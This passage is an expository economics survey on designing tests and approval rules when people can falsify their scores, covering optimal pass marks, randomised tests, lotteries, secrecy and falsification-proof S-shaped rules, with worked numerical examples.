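
The table follows the example as γ rises, with all amounts per head of the population and rounded.

| γ | Receiver's gain with a pass mark of 0 | Receiver's gain with the best test | Share of agents approved | Spent on falsification | Agents' payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
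| 1.3 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

As falsification becomes more expensive, the receiver's gain rises to 0.40 and then stays there. The agents' payoff rises, then falls, then rises again, and Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this pattern holds in general.

When falsification costs are low, a rise in cost lets the designer increase the top approval probability, which benefits every agent with some chance of approval. In the intermediate region, the top probability is already 1. A further rise only lets her reduce the chances of agents below the operational standard, and it makes reaching that standard more expensive for compliant agents. Once costs are high, she can lower the operational standard as they rise, so fewer compliant agents have to falsify, and those who do can falsify by less.

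If heavier fines raise γ from 1.3 to 1.5, the receiver gains less than 0.01 and the agents lose about 0.05. A further rise to 2 doesn't benefit the receiver, but it more than doubles the agents' payoff if the designer lowers the pass mark from 2 to 1. A regulator who increases penalties without lowering the pass mark will turn away agents who deserve to pass.

Perez-Richet and Skreta divide the loss from falsification into two parts. The direct loss is what agents spend on falsifying. The informational loss is what the receiver and the agents could jointly gain if someone who knew the agents' states allocated approvals better. At γ = 1.3, the direct loss is 0.23. The test approves 41.6% of agents, and giving the same number of approvals to the best agents would raise the receiver's gain by only 0.006. The informational loss is much larger at γ = 1, where the test approves 34% of agents although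 40% are compliant. Approving exactly the compliant agents would add 0.09 for the receiver and 0.06 for the agents. With a direct loss of 0.18, the total loss is 0.33.

At high falsification costs, the receiver makes no mistakes, so the informational loss is zero. But at γ = 1.5 the agents spend 0.27 to obtain approvals worth 0.40, which uses up more than two thirds of the value. Some of this may not be a loss to society. If the cost is mainly expected fines, the state receives the money, whereas engineering work on defeat devices is wasted.

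These figures also leave out a political risk. A regulator who set emissions tests this way would be relying on the makers of clean cars to cheat. In their later work, Perez-Richet and Skreta warn that a rule may become politically unsustainable once evidence of falsification is public, and they study rules under which no one falsifies.

### If agents do not break ties as the designer hopes

The optimal test leaves many agents indifferent between honesty and falsification. At γ = 1.3, if all the indifferent noncompliant agents faked a 2, the receiver's gain would drop from 0.39 to 0.22.

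The designer can fix this with little loss. If she rejects every compliant input below 2, compliant agents strictly prefer to falsify. If she also adds one percentage point to the approval chance of every noncompliant input, noncompliant agents strictly prefer to stay honest. The extra approvals lower the receiver's payoff by 0.009 per agent. She does not need this margin with a plain pass mark in the high-cost region, because only an agent exactly at the baseline is indifferent.

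A more serious problem is that some agents may never falsify. The theory assumes that agents with the same state behave alike, but in practice some have scruples and others lack the skill. Suppose γ is 2 and a quarter of agents, whatever their state, never falsify. A pass mark of 1 now rejects honest agents whose states are between 0 and 1, and the receiver gets 0.375. A mark of 0 gives her 0.325, and the best plain pass mark, 0.75, gives her 0.381. If a share *h* of agents never falsify, the best plain mark in this example is 1 − *h*, so it moves closer to the baseline as the share of honest agents rises.

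A designer could apply this to the bunching example from the previous section, where the pass mark was 60 and two fifths of the candidates within five points of it falsified. If 60 is also the score that deserves approval, and the receiver's gain or loss grows by the same amount with each point away from 60, the best plain mark is 62 or 63. A mark of 65 would stop all the undeserving candidates, but it would also fail the honest majority of those between 60 and 64.

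When agents differ in their ability to falsify, a high score can come from a good agent or from one who is good at falsifying. Perez-Richet and Skreta later extended their framework to cases where only the agent knows his ability to falsify. They show that the best mechanism may then involve asking the agent to report his type and telling him which score to submit, possibly a false one.

### If the designer has the wrong cost

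A designer who believes that γ is 2 sets the pass mark at 1. If γ is actually 1.9, agents slightly below the baseline pass and the receiver still gets 0.399. If γ is 1.5, she gets 0.30. If it is 1.3, agents down to −2.33 find it worthwhile to reach the mark, and the test is worth nothing. Underestimating γ does less harm. If γ is actually 3, the mark is too high for agents between 0 and 0.5, and the receiver gets 0.375.

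Small errors do little damage here because the population is evenly spread. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) show that they can do much more damage in other populations. They study classifiers, automated rules that sort people into "approve" and "reject", when people can alter their data at a cost. For any two different costs in a broad class, they construct a population in which a classifier that makes no mistakes under one cost does no better than a coin toss under the other. This is a worst case, and it resembles a population in which nearly everyone sits just below the baseline, so that slightly overestimating the cost lets them all pass.

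Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all plausible costs. Suppose the designer knows only that γ lies between 1.5 and 2. A pass mark of 1 is ideal if γ is 2, and a mark of 2 is ideal if γ is 1.5, but each yields 0.30 if γ takes the other value. A mark of 1.5 guarantees her 0.375 in either case.

This approach suits a regulator who gets only one attempt. A designer who can repeat the test may learn from how agents respond. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) studies this situation when agents differ in their ability to manipulate and the designer doesn't know those abilities. It notes that most earlier work assumed the ability was uniform or known. The rule may also change the cost of cheating. For example, a stricter pass mark could create a market for better cheating software. In a simulation with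 10,000 data points, *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) finds that a classifier that accounts for this effect is more accurate than one that ignores it.

### If quality has more than one dimension

A single pass mark is suitable when one number describes quality. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider an agent who must meet two criteria, such as a bank that needs enough liquid assets and not too much debt. The test designer must never approve an unqualified agent and, within that limit, wants to approve as many qualified ones as possible. If agents can fake their qualities but not improve them, she again has to make both tests stricter than the true criteria. Unlike in the one-dimensional case, this excludes some qualified agents even if falsification is expensive.

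With two criteria, pass marks high enough to keep out unqualified agents can also keep out qualified ones. Suppose the criteria are independent, both tests take place at once, and faking costs as much as the straight-line distance between the true and the fake qualities. An agent who easily meets one criterion but just misses the other has to fake only the second. To keep him out, the designer must raise each pass mark by 1, the value of approval. But an agent who barely meets both criteria must then fake both, which costs √2, or about 1.41. That is more than approval is worth, so he stays away although he is qualified. With one criterion, raising the pass mark by 1 would keep out only the unqualified.

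Qiu and Shan also examine agents who can improve their true qualities at a cost but cannot fake them. In that case, the designer should set each test at the true criterion and hold both tests at once. Anyone who passes is by then qualified, so a higher standard would only turn away people the designer wants. Whether to raise the pass mark therefore depends on how agents reach it. If most of the candidates just above the mark reached it by studying, the designer should leave it at the baseline.

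## Deciding whether to add randomness

The optimal test in the previous section randomly approves some inputs below the operational standard. When falsification is easy, it also randomly rejects some inputs that meet the standard.

### Two uses of chance

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half the candidates are good and half are bad, and faking a good input uses up half of what passing is worth to a bad candidate. If the test passes only good inputs, every bad candidate fakes one and passes, so the test is 50% accurate. If the test also passes a random half of the bad inputs, faking raises a bad candidate's chance of passing from 50% to 100%. That gain only equals what he loses by faking, so he stays honest. The test then classifies all the good candidates and half the bad ones correctly, which makes it 75% accurate.

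The designer could get the same accuracy by failing every bad input and a random half of the good ones. Either way, a good input is 50 percentage points more likely to pass than a bad one, and only this gap matters to a candidate considering cheating.

The designer should pass near misses when the average candidate is worth approving, and fail some good candidates otherwise. Suppose again that a good candidate is worth +1 to the receiver and a bad one −1. If 30 out of 100 are good, passing half the bad ones would let in 35 bad candidates along with the 30 good ones, so the receiver would do better to reject everybody. Failing half the good ones lets in 15 good candidates and no bad ones, for a gain of 15. If 60 are good, passing half the bad ones yields 60 − 20 = 40, while failing half the good ones yields 30.

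### When an exact test is enough

When falsification is expensive, the designer needs neither method and can just raise the pass mark. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, candidates with at least 50 are qualified, and each faked point costs a third of the value of approval. A pass mark of 52 lets through exactly the qualified candidates, so no lottery can be more accurate. Braverman and Garg contrast this with judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the required number has to rise, and once it exceeds what a study can hold, no exact rule works well.

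The table shows how much chance adds in the previous section's example, where the receiver can gain at most 0.40.

| γ (scale of falsification costs) | Receiver's gain with the best plain pass mark | Receiver's gain with the best random test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

The best test at 0.5 brings a gain but badly harms the agents, because it rejects 60% of those who deserve approval.

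Experiments on real data show a similar pattern. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compared the best single decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, with a random choice between two trees. On three data sets, the random choice was more accurate when gaming costs were intermediate, and adding more trees helped little. In simulations in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), however, randomisation had a smaller and less stable effect than other measures on how many firms clustered near a rule's threshold, and noisy limits on outcomes accounted for more of the reduction in consumer harm.

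Randomness can be worthwhile even when a plain pass mark is accurate, if the designer cares how much qualified candidates spend on faking. Suppose there is one candidate at each score in the 1-to-100 example. With a pass mark of 52, the candidates at 50 and 51 spend two thirds and one third of the value of an approval, for a total of 1. The designer could instead pass a score of 49 a third of the time, a score of 50 two thirds of the time, and any higher score always. Each extra point then raises the chance of passing by at most a third, so nobody gains by faking. The expected number of mistakes is two thirds, half from the candidate at 49 and half from the one at 50. If a mistake counts as much as spending the full value of one approval, the total loss falls from 1 to two thirds. Braverman and Garg prove that under this weighting, if a large lie never costs more than smaller lies that add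 up to it, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to fake. The proof fails if the designer gives spending less weight than mistakes.

### Keeping the score from the receiver

A random test works only if the receiver cannot undo the randomness. In the half-and-half example, all candidates submit honest inputs under the random test. A receiver who saw those inputs would approve the good candidates and reject the bad ones. Bad candidates would foresee this and fake theirs, and the test would be useless again. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every exact one, a decision maker who sees the inputs can do better by breaking the rule she announced.

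The designer can solve the problem by building the draw into the test and reporting only "approve" or "reject". In the example, two thirds of the candidates who get "approve" are good and all those who get "reject" are bad, so it is in the receiver's interest to follow the report. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the receiver will always follow the report of an optimal test, which is why the designer doesn't need the power to bind her. The designer could have chosen a test that gives everyone the same chance of approval, so the best test must do at least as well as approving everybody or rejecting everybody. Under the best test, the candidates who get "approve" therefore can't be bad on average, because rejecting everybody would then be better, and those who get "reject" can't be good on average, because approving everybody would then be better.

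An agency that both tests and decides therefore has to keep the scores from its own decision makers. Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement itself noisy, because it is easier to commit to having less information than to ignoring information one has. If bad candidates look good half the time for reasons outside their control, a receiver who approves everyone who looks good is right 75% of the time, as before. The result has to be final, though, because a bad candidate who can take the test twice has a 75% chance of passing at least once.

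The noise must be large enough that faking one more point never raises the chance of passing by more than the point costs, with cost measured as a fraction of the value of passing. If faking a point costs 0.1, a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points is just enough. If some candidates can fake a point for 0.05, the designer needs a standard deviation of 8 points.

Noise can also make a test fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can game it. Without noise, the ideal pass mark would be 10 points above the baseline for candidates whose faking costs 0.1 a point and 20 points above it for those whose faking costs 0.05, so any single mark misjudges at least one group. Braverman and Garg study two equally qualified groups whose costs differ moderately, and find that decisions are less accurate for the smaller group whether its costs are higher or lower. With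 enough noise nobody fakes, so decisions are equally accurate for both groups and, in some cases, more accurate overall.

### Contests and lotteries

When a university has a fixed number of places, competition raises the pass mark automatically. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, ask when such a contest is better than a lottery. They find that with many applicants and places, the best rule uses a lottery around the cutoff and ranks everyone else by score, if the designer gives some weight to the applicants' payoffs.

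Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, there are places for 40% of applicants, and each faked point costs a twentieth of what a place is worth. If the places go to the highest scores, the cutoff rises to 80, and applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 fake their way up to it. The best 40% get in, but those who fake their scores spend a quarter of the total value of all the places on doing so.

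Now suppose the university admits everyone above 70 and nobody below 50, and between those scores, each extra point raises the chance of admission by 5 percentage points. This rule fills as many places as the contest, and nobody gains by faking. The average true score of those admitted falls only from 80 to 79.6, because the lottery affects only applicants close to the cutoff. Applicants with true scores between 50 and 80 have a higher expected payoff than in the contest, and nobody has a lower one. A university that cared only about its students' scores would still prefer the contest.

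Li and Qiu also show that a lottery is never optimal if it is too weak to stop falsification among the applicants it covers. The designer should either remove those applicants' reason to falsify or rank them strictly by score. As more applicants compete for a single prize, the best rule gets closer to giving it to the top scorer. But a lottery among the very best applicants still helps the designer, because they are almost equally deserving and would otherwise put a lot of resources into outdoing one another.

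### Errors that do not deter

Noise deters falsification only if it narrows the gap between the results of honest and false inputs. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model of probation, deliberate errors do not narrow it. Suppose a monthly test exposes 10% of workers who shirk and none who make an effort, and the employer dismisses those it exposes. If she adds a 2% risk of mistaken dismissal for everyone, the dismissal rates become 12% and 2%. A bad worker who imitates a good one still reduces his risk by 10 points, and the employer now loses good workers too. She would do better to test less intensively and take longer to decide.

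In a one-off test that already passes every good input, extra passes can only go to bad inputs, so they always narrow the gap between the pass rates of good and bad inputs. Cetemen and Dilmé's result also assumes that effort never makes a worker less likely to pass or more likely to fail. It concerns errors the employer adds on purpose, not unavoidable ones.

Randomising the decision is also pointless if agents cannot fake evidence. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a 2006 result by Glazer and Rubinstein that neither randomness nor commitment helps the receiver in that case.

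### Objections from the unlucky

The two uses of chance harm different people. If a regulator passes some cars that are slightly too dirty, the public breathes the exhaust. If she fails some clean cars at random, she harms makers who have done nothing wrong and may be able to prove it in court. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, which would rule out an open lottery. A noisy measurement can technically satisfy such a law, since everyone with the same reported score gets the same result, but a rejected candidate who can show that his true quality meets the standard still has a grievance.

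The designer's best defence to a good candidate rejected by the lottery is that an exact test might have been no better for him. In the example with 30 good candidates out of 100, the receiver approves none of them after an exact test. With the lottery, 15 of the good candidates are approved and the other 15 are no worse off than under the exact test. The designer cannot use this defence when falsification is expensive, because a plain pass mark would then have let all the good candidates through.

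Public tolerance for lotteries may also depend on who can lose. For decades the Netherlands chose medical students by a lottery that gave better odds to applicants with better school grades, though its purpose was not to deter falsification. After an outcry in the 1990s over a pupil with near-perfect grades who repeatedly lost the draw, the government guaranteed places to pupils with an average of at least 8 out of 10 and kept the lottery for the rest. The revised system resembled Li and Qiu's rule in accepting top scorers for certain and leaving those in the middle to chance. Li and Qiu also cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), who used Turkish data and found that allocating college places at random, especially among low scorers, reduces students' stress overall.

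### Keeping the rule secret instead

Hiding the pass mark might reduce gaming without a lottery, but some information is bound to leak, as Braverman and Garg point out, and applicants will try to work out the rest. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that people often justify secrecy by the fear of gaming, notably in credit scoring. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error from hiding a rule instead of publishing it. When this price is positive, the designer should publish the rule.

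Secrecy can be especially harmful while the designer is still learning which rule to use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule gets 0.9 times the weight of the one that followed it, hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's mistakes by around ten in the worst case. Applicants who misjudge the rule may falsify even when it doesn't help them, which makes it harder for the designer to infer their true qualities from what they submit. A designer who knew the best rule from the start could avoid these mistakes by using it throughout.

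Geary and Gouk compare keeping a fixed rule secret with publishing a lottery over rules. Secrecy can work better as long as each applicant acts alone, but it loses this advantage once applicants pool a small number of observations. The lottery doesn't depend on secrecy because the designer draws a rule separately for each decision, so applicants who know the odds still can't tell which rule they will face.

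A designer who is still learning may do better to reveal the result of the random draw as well as the odds. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that announcing the chosen rule before each applicant responds can reduce the designer's long-run losses, because the designer can then predict the response. If the test is settled and many agents take and discuss it, the designer should publish the odds but make the draw only after the agents have submitted their inputs.

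## Deciding whether to require honest scores

A lottery can spare agents the cost of cheating. But Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that when falsification is covert, the most accurate test usually makes many deserving agents cheat. A designer who finds this unacceptable can use only rules under which honesty is always an agent's best choice, at some loss of accuracy. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether a large lie costs the agent more or less per unit than a small one.

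### Rules that give no reason to cheat

Let α(*s*) be the chance of approval for an input *s*, and let *c*(*t*|*s*) be the full cost of making *s* look like *t*. In these terms, a rule is falsification-proof if, for any pair of states, the gain from faking never exceeds the cost:

α(*t*) − α(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*)

A pass mark fails this condition wherever small lies cost little, because an agent just below the mark can go from certain rejection to certain approval by telling one. The chance of approval has to rise gradually with the score instead. The university lottery in the previous section meets the condition exactly, because each extra point raised the chance of admission by just as much as it cost to fake.

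When agents compete, even a strict ranking can meet the condition for low scorers. Suppose three applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the best one wins a single prize. An applicant with score *s* wins with probability *s*². An extra 0.01 raises his chance by about 0.4 percentage points if his score is 0.2, and by 1.6 points if it is 0.8. If faking an extra 0.01 is as bad for him as losing 1 percentage point of his chance of winning, only applicants above 0.5 gain from faking. Li and Qiu call the range below 0.5 a "no-tension" interval and find that the best rule ranks applicants there strictly.

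If the designer requires honest scores, her rule can depend only on the score. Suppose she offered better odds to agents who said they were skilled at falsification. Nothing would stop agents from lying about their skill, so all agents with the same true score would claim whichever skill brought the best odds. If she permits falsification, she can sometimes distinguish between agents with the same true score.

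Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate this with a college that has four equally common kinds of applicant. Low scorers are worth 3 to the college if they like football and −1 if they don't, and high scorers are worth 4 and 2. Only the applicant knows whether he likes football, and the burden of faking a high score equals the value of a place. A rule under which nobody fakes has to treat all low scorers alike, so the college admits everybody and gains an average of 2 per applicant. If it admits only applicants with high scores, and the low scorers who like football fake one, it gains 2.25. But the other low scorers face the same burden and the same reward, so this works only if they happen to stay honest.

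### The S-shaped rule

Perez-Richet and Skreta derive the most accurate honest rule for two kinds of cost, one with increasing returns to falsification and one with decreasing returns. Returns are increasing if aiming for a higher score adds less to the cost for an agent whose true score is lower, and decreasing if it adds more. If the cost depends only on the size of the lie, returns are increasing when each extra unit of falsification costs less than the one before, as with cheating software, and decreasing when it costs more, as with a fine that grows faster than the lie.

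To illustrate increasing returns, suppose the population is the same as before, with states spread evenly from −3 to 2 and a baseline standard of 0. A lie of *x* units costs ln(1 + *x*)/ln 3, so a lie of 1 unit costs 0.63 and a lie of 2 units costs 1. If the designer does not require honesty, a pass mark of 2 perfectly separates compliant from noncompliant agents, and the receiver gets the full 0.40 per agent.

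The best honest rule rejects every input below −1 and approves every input above 1. Between them, the chance of approval is

- ½(1 − ln(1 + 2|*s*|)/ln 3) if *s* is noncompliant;
- ½(1 + ln(1 + 2|*s*|)/ln 3) if *s* is compliant.

The table compares the two rules from the agent's side.

| True state | Chance of approval under the honest rule | Chance of approval with a pass mark of 2 | Spent on reaching the mark | Payoff with the pass mark |
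|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Perez-Richet and Skreta call the range over which the chance of approval rises, here −1 to 1, the growth interval. The average state within it is always zero. If the average were positive, the designer could benefit the receiver by raising everybody's chance there by a percentage point, without changing the differences between their chances. If it were negative, she could lower everybody's chance. She wants a narrow interval because all her mistakes occur inside it. But the chance of approval can rise from 0 to 100% only if faking the top of the interval from the bottom costs at least 1, so in this example the interval has to be 2 units wide.

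Inside the interval, each noncompliant state is paired with a compliant one so that the average state of the agents between them is zero. Because the population is evenly spread, −0.5 is paired with 0.5. If compliant agents were half as common as noncompliant ones, −0.5 would be paired with 0.71. The difference in the chance of approval between two paired states equals the cost of faking one from the other. An agent at −0.5 who faked a 0.5 would raise his chance of approval from 18% to 82%, but faking would cost him 0.63, so he would gain nothing.

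The rule is S-shaped. Partners near the baseline are close together, and with increasing returns the first part of a lie is the hardest per unit. The designer can therefore let approval rise steeply around the baseline, where she most wants a sharp distinction. The slope is 91 percentage points per unit at 0 and 30 at the ends of the interval.

Sometimes falsification is so easy that the probability of approval cannot rise from 0 to 100% even over the widest interval with an average of zero. If the designer would reject everybody without a test, she then gives the worst agents no chance of approval and the best ones a chance below 100%. If she would approve everybody without a test, she approves the best for certain and gives even the worst some chance.

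### Approval as a transport problem

Perez-Richet and Skreta recast the designer's problem as a transport problem to find the rule for increasing returns. The classic version is to find the cheapest way to move piles of earth into holes with the same total volume.

We can picture states as places along a road. Each noncompliant state has a pile whose volume is the number of agents there multiplied by how far they fall short of the baseline. Each compliant state has a hole whose volume is the number of agents there multiplied by how far they exceed the baseline. The piles and holes in the growth interval have the same total volume because the average state is zero.

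The chance of approval acts as the local price of earth. The designer wants high prices at the holes and low prices at the piles. But if the price at a hole exceeded the price at a pile by more than the cost of transport, the owner of the pile would ship his earth there. A falsification-proof rule is one that makes no such shipment profitable. By a standard result, the best prices differ by exactly the cost of transport along every route used in the cheapest transport plan, so the designer only has to find that plan.

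With increasing returns, the cheapest plan sends the nearest pile to the nearest hole and the farthest pile to the farthest hole. Suppose equal piles are at −1 and −2, and equal holes are at 1 and 2. Moving −1 to 1 and −2 to 2 costs 1.00 + 1.46 = 2.46, while moving −1 to 2 and −2 to 1 costs 2.52 because each trip is 3 units. The pairs in the cheapest plan are the partners described above. In the full example, this plan costs 0.075 per agent in the population, which equals the receiver's gain from approvals within the growth interval. The receiver gains the other 0.30 from agents above 1.

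### The price of honesty and its value to agents

The honest rule gives the receiver 0.375 instead of 0.400, a loss of 6.25%. It approves 40% of agents, as the pass mark does, but about a tenth of those approvals go to noncompliant agents, and it turns away about a tenth of compliant agents. The agents' average payoff rises from 0.164 to 0.400, a gain of 144%, because nobody spends anything on falsification.

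Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that with increasing returns, the best honest rule leaves no agent worse off than the most accurate test does, whatever his state. Noncompliant agents get a better chance of approval. Compliant agents may get a worse one, but what they save by not falsifying at least makes up for it.

Agents benefit more and the receiver loses less as the cost curve bends more. In the table, a lie of 2 units always costs 1, but smaller lies cost more in each successive row.

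| Cost of a lie of *x* units | Cost of a 1-unit lie | Receiver's loss from honesty | Agents' gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*/2 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 100% |
| ln(1 + *x*)/ln 3 | 0.63 | 6.25% | 144% |
| 1.5*x*/(1 + *x*) | 0.75 | 4.4% | 209% |

The last row is the earlier pass-mark example with γ = 1.5. If the curve bends far enough, the falsification cost of nearly every lie is close to 1. An agent who has to falsify then keeps almost none of the value of approval, while an honest rule can go almost straight from rejection to approval at the baseline. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the receiver's loss can be made arbitrarily small and the agents' gain arbitrarily large in this way.

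The agents' gain has a limit if the designer can set the pass mark low enough for some agents to pass without lying. If a lie of 1 unit already costs 1, the pass mark is 1, and agents above it spend nothing on lying, so they have nothing to save. The gain then approaches 100% as the curve bends more sharply.

A designer who wants honesty should not just use the most accurate test and hope that agents stay honest. In the earlier pass-mark example with γ = 1.3, that test gives the receiver 0.21 if every agent is honest, while the rule designed for honest agents gives her 0.36.

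Making cheating easier, which corresponds to a lower γ, always makes honest rules less accurate, but it doesn't hurt every agent. When γ falls from 2 to 1.5 in that example, the growth interval widens from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between −1 and 1. The chance of approval rises from 0 to 12.5% for an agent at −0.5 and falls from 100% to 87.5% for an agent at 0.5. Once the shortfall described above appears, further falls in γ affect all agents in the same direction. A fall from 1.25 to 1 reduces everyone's chance by a fifth, but it would raise everyone's chance if the average state were positive.

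### When honesty hurts both sides

With decreasing returns, a large lie costs at least as much as the small lies that add up to it, so if no tiny lie is worthwhile, no large one is either. The designer therefore only has to limit how steeply approval rises from each state to the next. If the cost depends only on the size of the lie, Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best honest rule rises in a straight line across the growth interval, with a slope equal to the cost per unit of tiny lies.

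This can greatly reduce the value of an honest test. In the earlier example, the expected fine is 0.10 for a lie of 1 unit but only 0.05 per unit for the smallest lies, so the approval rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points per unit. In the same population, it rises from zero at −2 to 20% at 2. The receiver gets 0.05 per agent, and the agents get 0.08.

Now suppose the designer allows cheating. She approves an input of 2 with probability 60% and rejects everything else. Every agent above −1 fakes a 2. The receiver gets 0.18 and the agents get 0.225 after the expected fines, so both sides do better than under the honest rule.

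If the cost of a lie is the square of its size, no rule that keeps scores honest gives the receiver any information. A lie of 1 unit costs 1, but a lie of 0.1 costs only 0.01. There are ten steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1, and the probability of approval can rise by at most one percentage point at each without making the lie worthwhile, or 10 points in total. With a hundred steps of 0.01, each costing 0.0001, the limit falls to 1 point in total. The limit approaches zero as the steps get smaller, so the probability of approval cannot rise at all. The designer has to approve everybody with the same probability, which may be zero.

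Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, a test can still be accurate if the designer lets agents falsify and faking the best state would cost an agent at the baseline more than approval is worth. In the example population, a pass mark of 1 approves exactly the compliant agents. The receiver gets 0.40, compared with nothing under a rule that requires honest scores, and the agents keep 0.33. A designer who relies mainly on fines should therefore find out what small lies cost before she requires honesty.

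### When honesty is best outright

So far the designer has cared only about accuracy. Suppose she also gives the agents' payoffs a weight of ζ, and counts harm to third parties equal to ξ times what agents spend on falsification. Such harm can be large. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that organ donations fell by 20–40% after a scandal over manipulated liver waiting lists in Germany. They also cite evidence that families who gave false addresses to Danish schools got better places at the expense of others.

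With increasing returns, and if a large downward lie never costs more than smaller ones that add up to it, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that an honest rule is the best of all rules whenever

*c*(ξ | −ζ) ≥ 1.

For an agent whose state is −ζ, faking a state of ξ must cost at least the full value of approval. If −ζ or ξ lies outside the range of states, the nearest end of the range replaces it. In the logarithmic example, a lie of 2 units costs 1, so the condition holds if ζ is 0 and ξ is 2.

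No amount of falsification is worthwhile if each unit spent on it does harm of 2 or more to others. Consider a compliant agent who is indifferent between honesty and faking. If he spends 0.1 on faking, his chance of approval must rise by 10 percentage points, so each unit of spending produces one extra approval. That approval is worth at most 2 to the receiver, because no agent has a state above 2.

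A regulator who cares about third parties can keep the original baseline, but a concern for agents also changes whom the designer wants to approve. With ζ = 1, approving an agent at −1 does no net harm, so the honest rule has to be centred on a lower baseline, −1 instead of 0.

Four things make the condition easier to meet:

- Agents find it harder to falsify.
- The designer gives more weight to the agents' payoffs.
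- Falsification does more harm to others.
- The score is a weaker guide to what the receiver gains from approval.

The last of these matters because accurately reporting a poor measure helps the receiver little. If each extra point on the score raised the receiver's expected gain by only half a unit, ξ would have to be only 1 in the example.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A designer choosing only between the pass mark of 2 and the honest rule would already prefer the honest rule at ξ = 0.11, since the receiver loses 0.025 and agents save 0.236. The stricter condition ensures that she can't do better with an intermediate rule that lets some agents cheat.

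### Nobody gains, nobody cheats, nobody can cheat

A falsification-proof rule gives agents no incentive to falsify their scores, though they may still be able to. If falsification were impossible, the designer could set a simple pass mark at the baseline and make no mistakes. Requiring honest scores leads to mistakes only because the rule has to remove the incentive to cheat.

A falsification-proof rule also doesn't guarantee that agents are honest, because an agent who gains nothing by cheating may lose nothing by it either. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that if a large lie never costs more than a series of smaller lies that add up to it, the designer can make any rule falsification-proof without changing what agents do or who gets approved. To do this, she approves each input with a probability equal to the payoff that an agent whose true state matches that input had under the old rule.

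Applied to the pass mark of 2 in the logarithmic example, this recipe approves an input of 1 with probability 37%, because an agent at 1 lost 0.63 by faking a 2 and kept 0.37. Under the new rule, he is indifferent between submitting an honest 1 and faking a 2. If he keeps faking, the receiver still gets 0.40 and he still loses 0.63. Most compliant agents then falsify, even though the rule is falsification-proof. The designer bears the loss from honesty only if she also wants agents to submit their true states.

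Under the best honest rule, many agents are exactly indifferent between cheating and being honest, a weakness it shares with the optimal test with falsification. When a regulator describes a test as falsification-proof, it is therefore worth asking whether agents strictly lose by cheating or just break even.

### Objections to honest rules

An honest rule approves some undeserving agents and rejects some deserving ones, so it is open to the same objections as the lotteries in the previous section. In the logarithmic example, the undeserving agents it approves make up 4% of the population, whereas the pass mark of 2 would approve no undeserving agents.

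The best honest rule is also sensitive to errors in the estimated cost of falsification. Under that rule, every noncompliant agent in the growth interval is indifferent between honesty and faking, so if falsification costs 5% less than the designer thinks, all of them cheat. An agent at −0.5, for example, fakes a score of 0.61 and raises his chance of passing from 18% to 86%. The receiver's gain drops from 0.375 to 0.26, while the pass mark of 2 would still give her almost 0.40. The designer can guard against this error by basing the honest rule on costs 5% below her estimate. Agents then have no reason to cheat even at the lower cost, and the receiver still gains 0.371 if the original estimate was right.

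Differences between agents are harder to deal with. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026, *Online Appendix to Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*) show that if the designer cannot observe who is good at falsifying, the rule has to deter the agents who find it easiest. In the earlier example, an honest rule gives the receiver 0.39 if γ is 2. If γ is 1 for 1% of agents and the designer insists that nobody may gain by cheating, she has to use the rule for γ = 1, which gives her 0.28. She would do better to keep the first rule and let the 1% cheat, because she would still get at least 0.38 even if every noncompliant agent among them were approved.

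If the designer can see which group an agent belongs to, and groups differ in their ability to game the test, she can use a separate rule for each group. When places are limited, she wants to give more of them to a group as falsification becomes harder there, because its scores become more reliable. Perez-Richet and Skreta give an example with two equal groups in which this change makes members of the other group worse off, although they haven't changed. Reserving enough places for that group protects its members.

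### Making every lie more expensive

Honest rules become more accurate when even the smallest lie has a substantial cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, with increasing returns, a set-up cost of *k* for any lie allows the probability of approval to jump by *k* at the baseline. If *k* is 1 or more, a simple pass mark at the baseline is falsification-proof, and the designer makes no mistakes.

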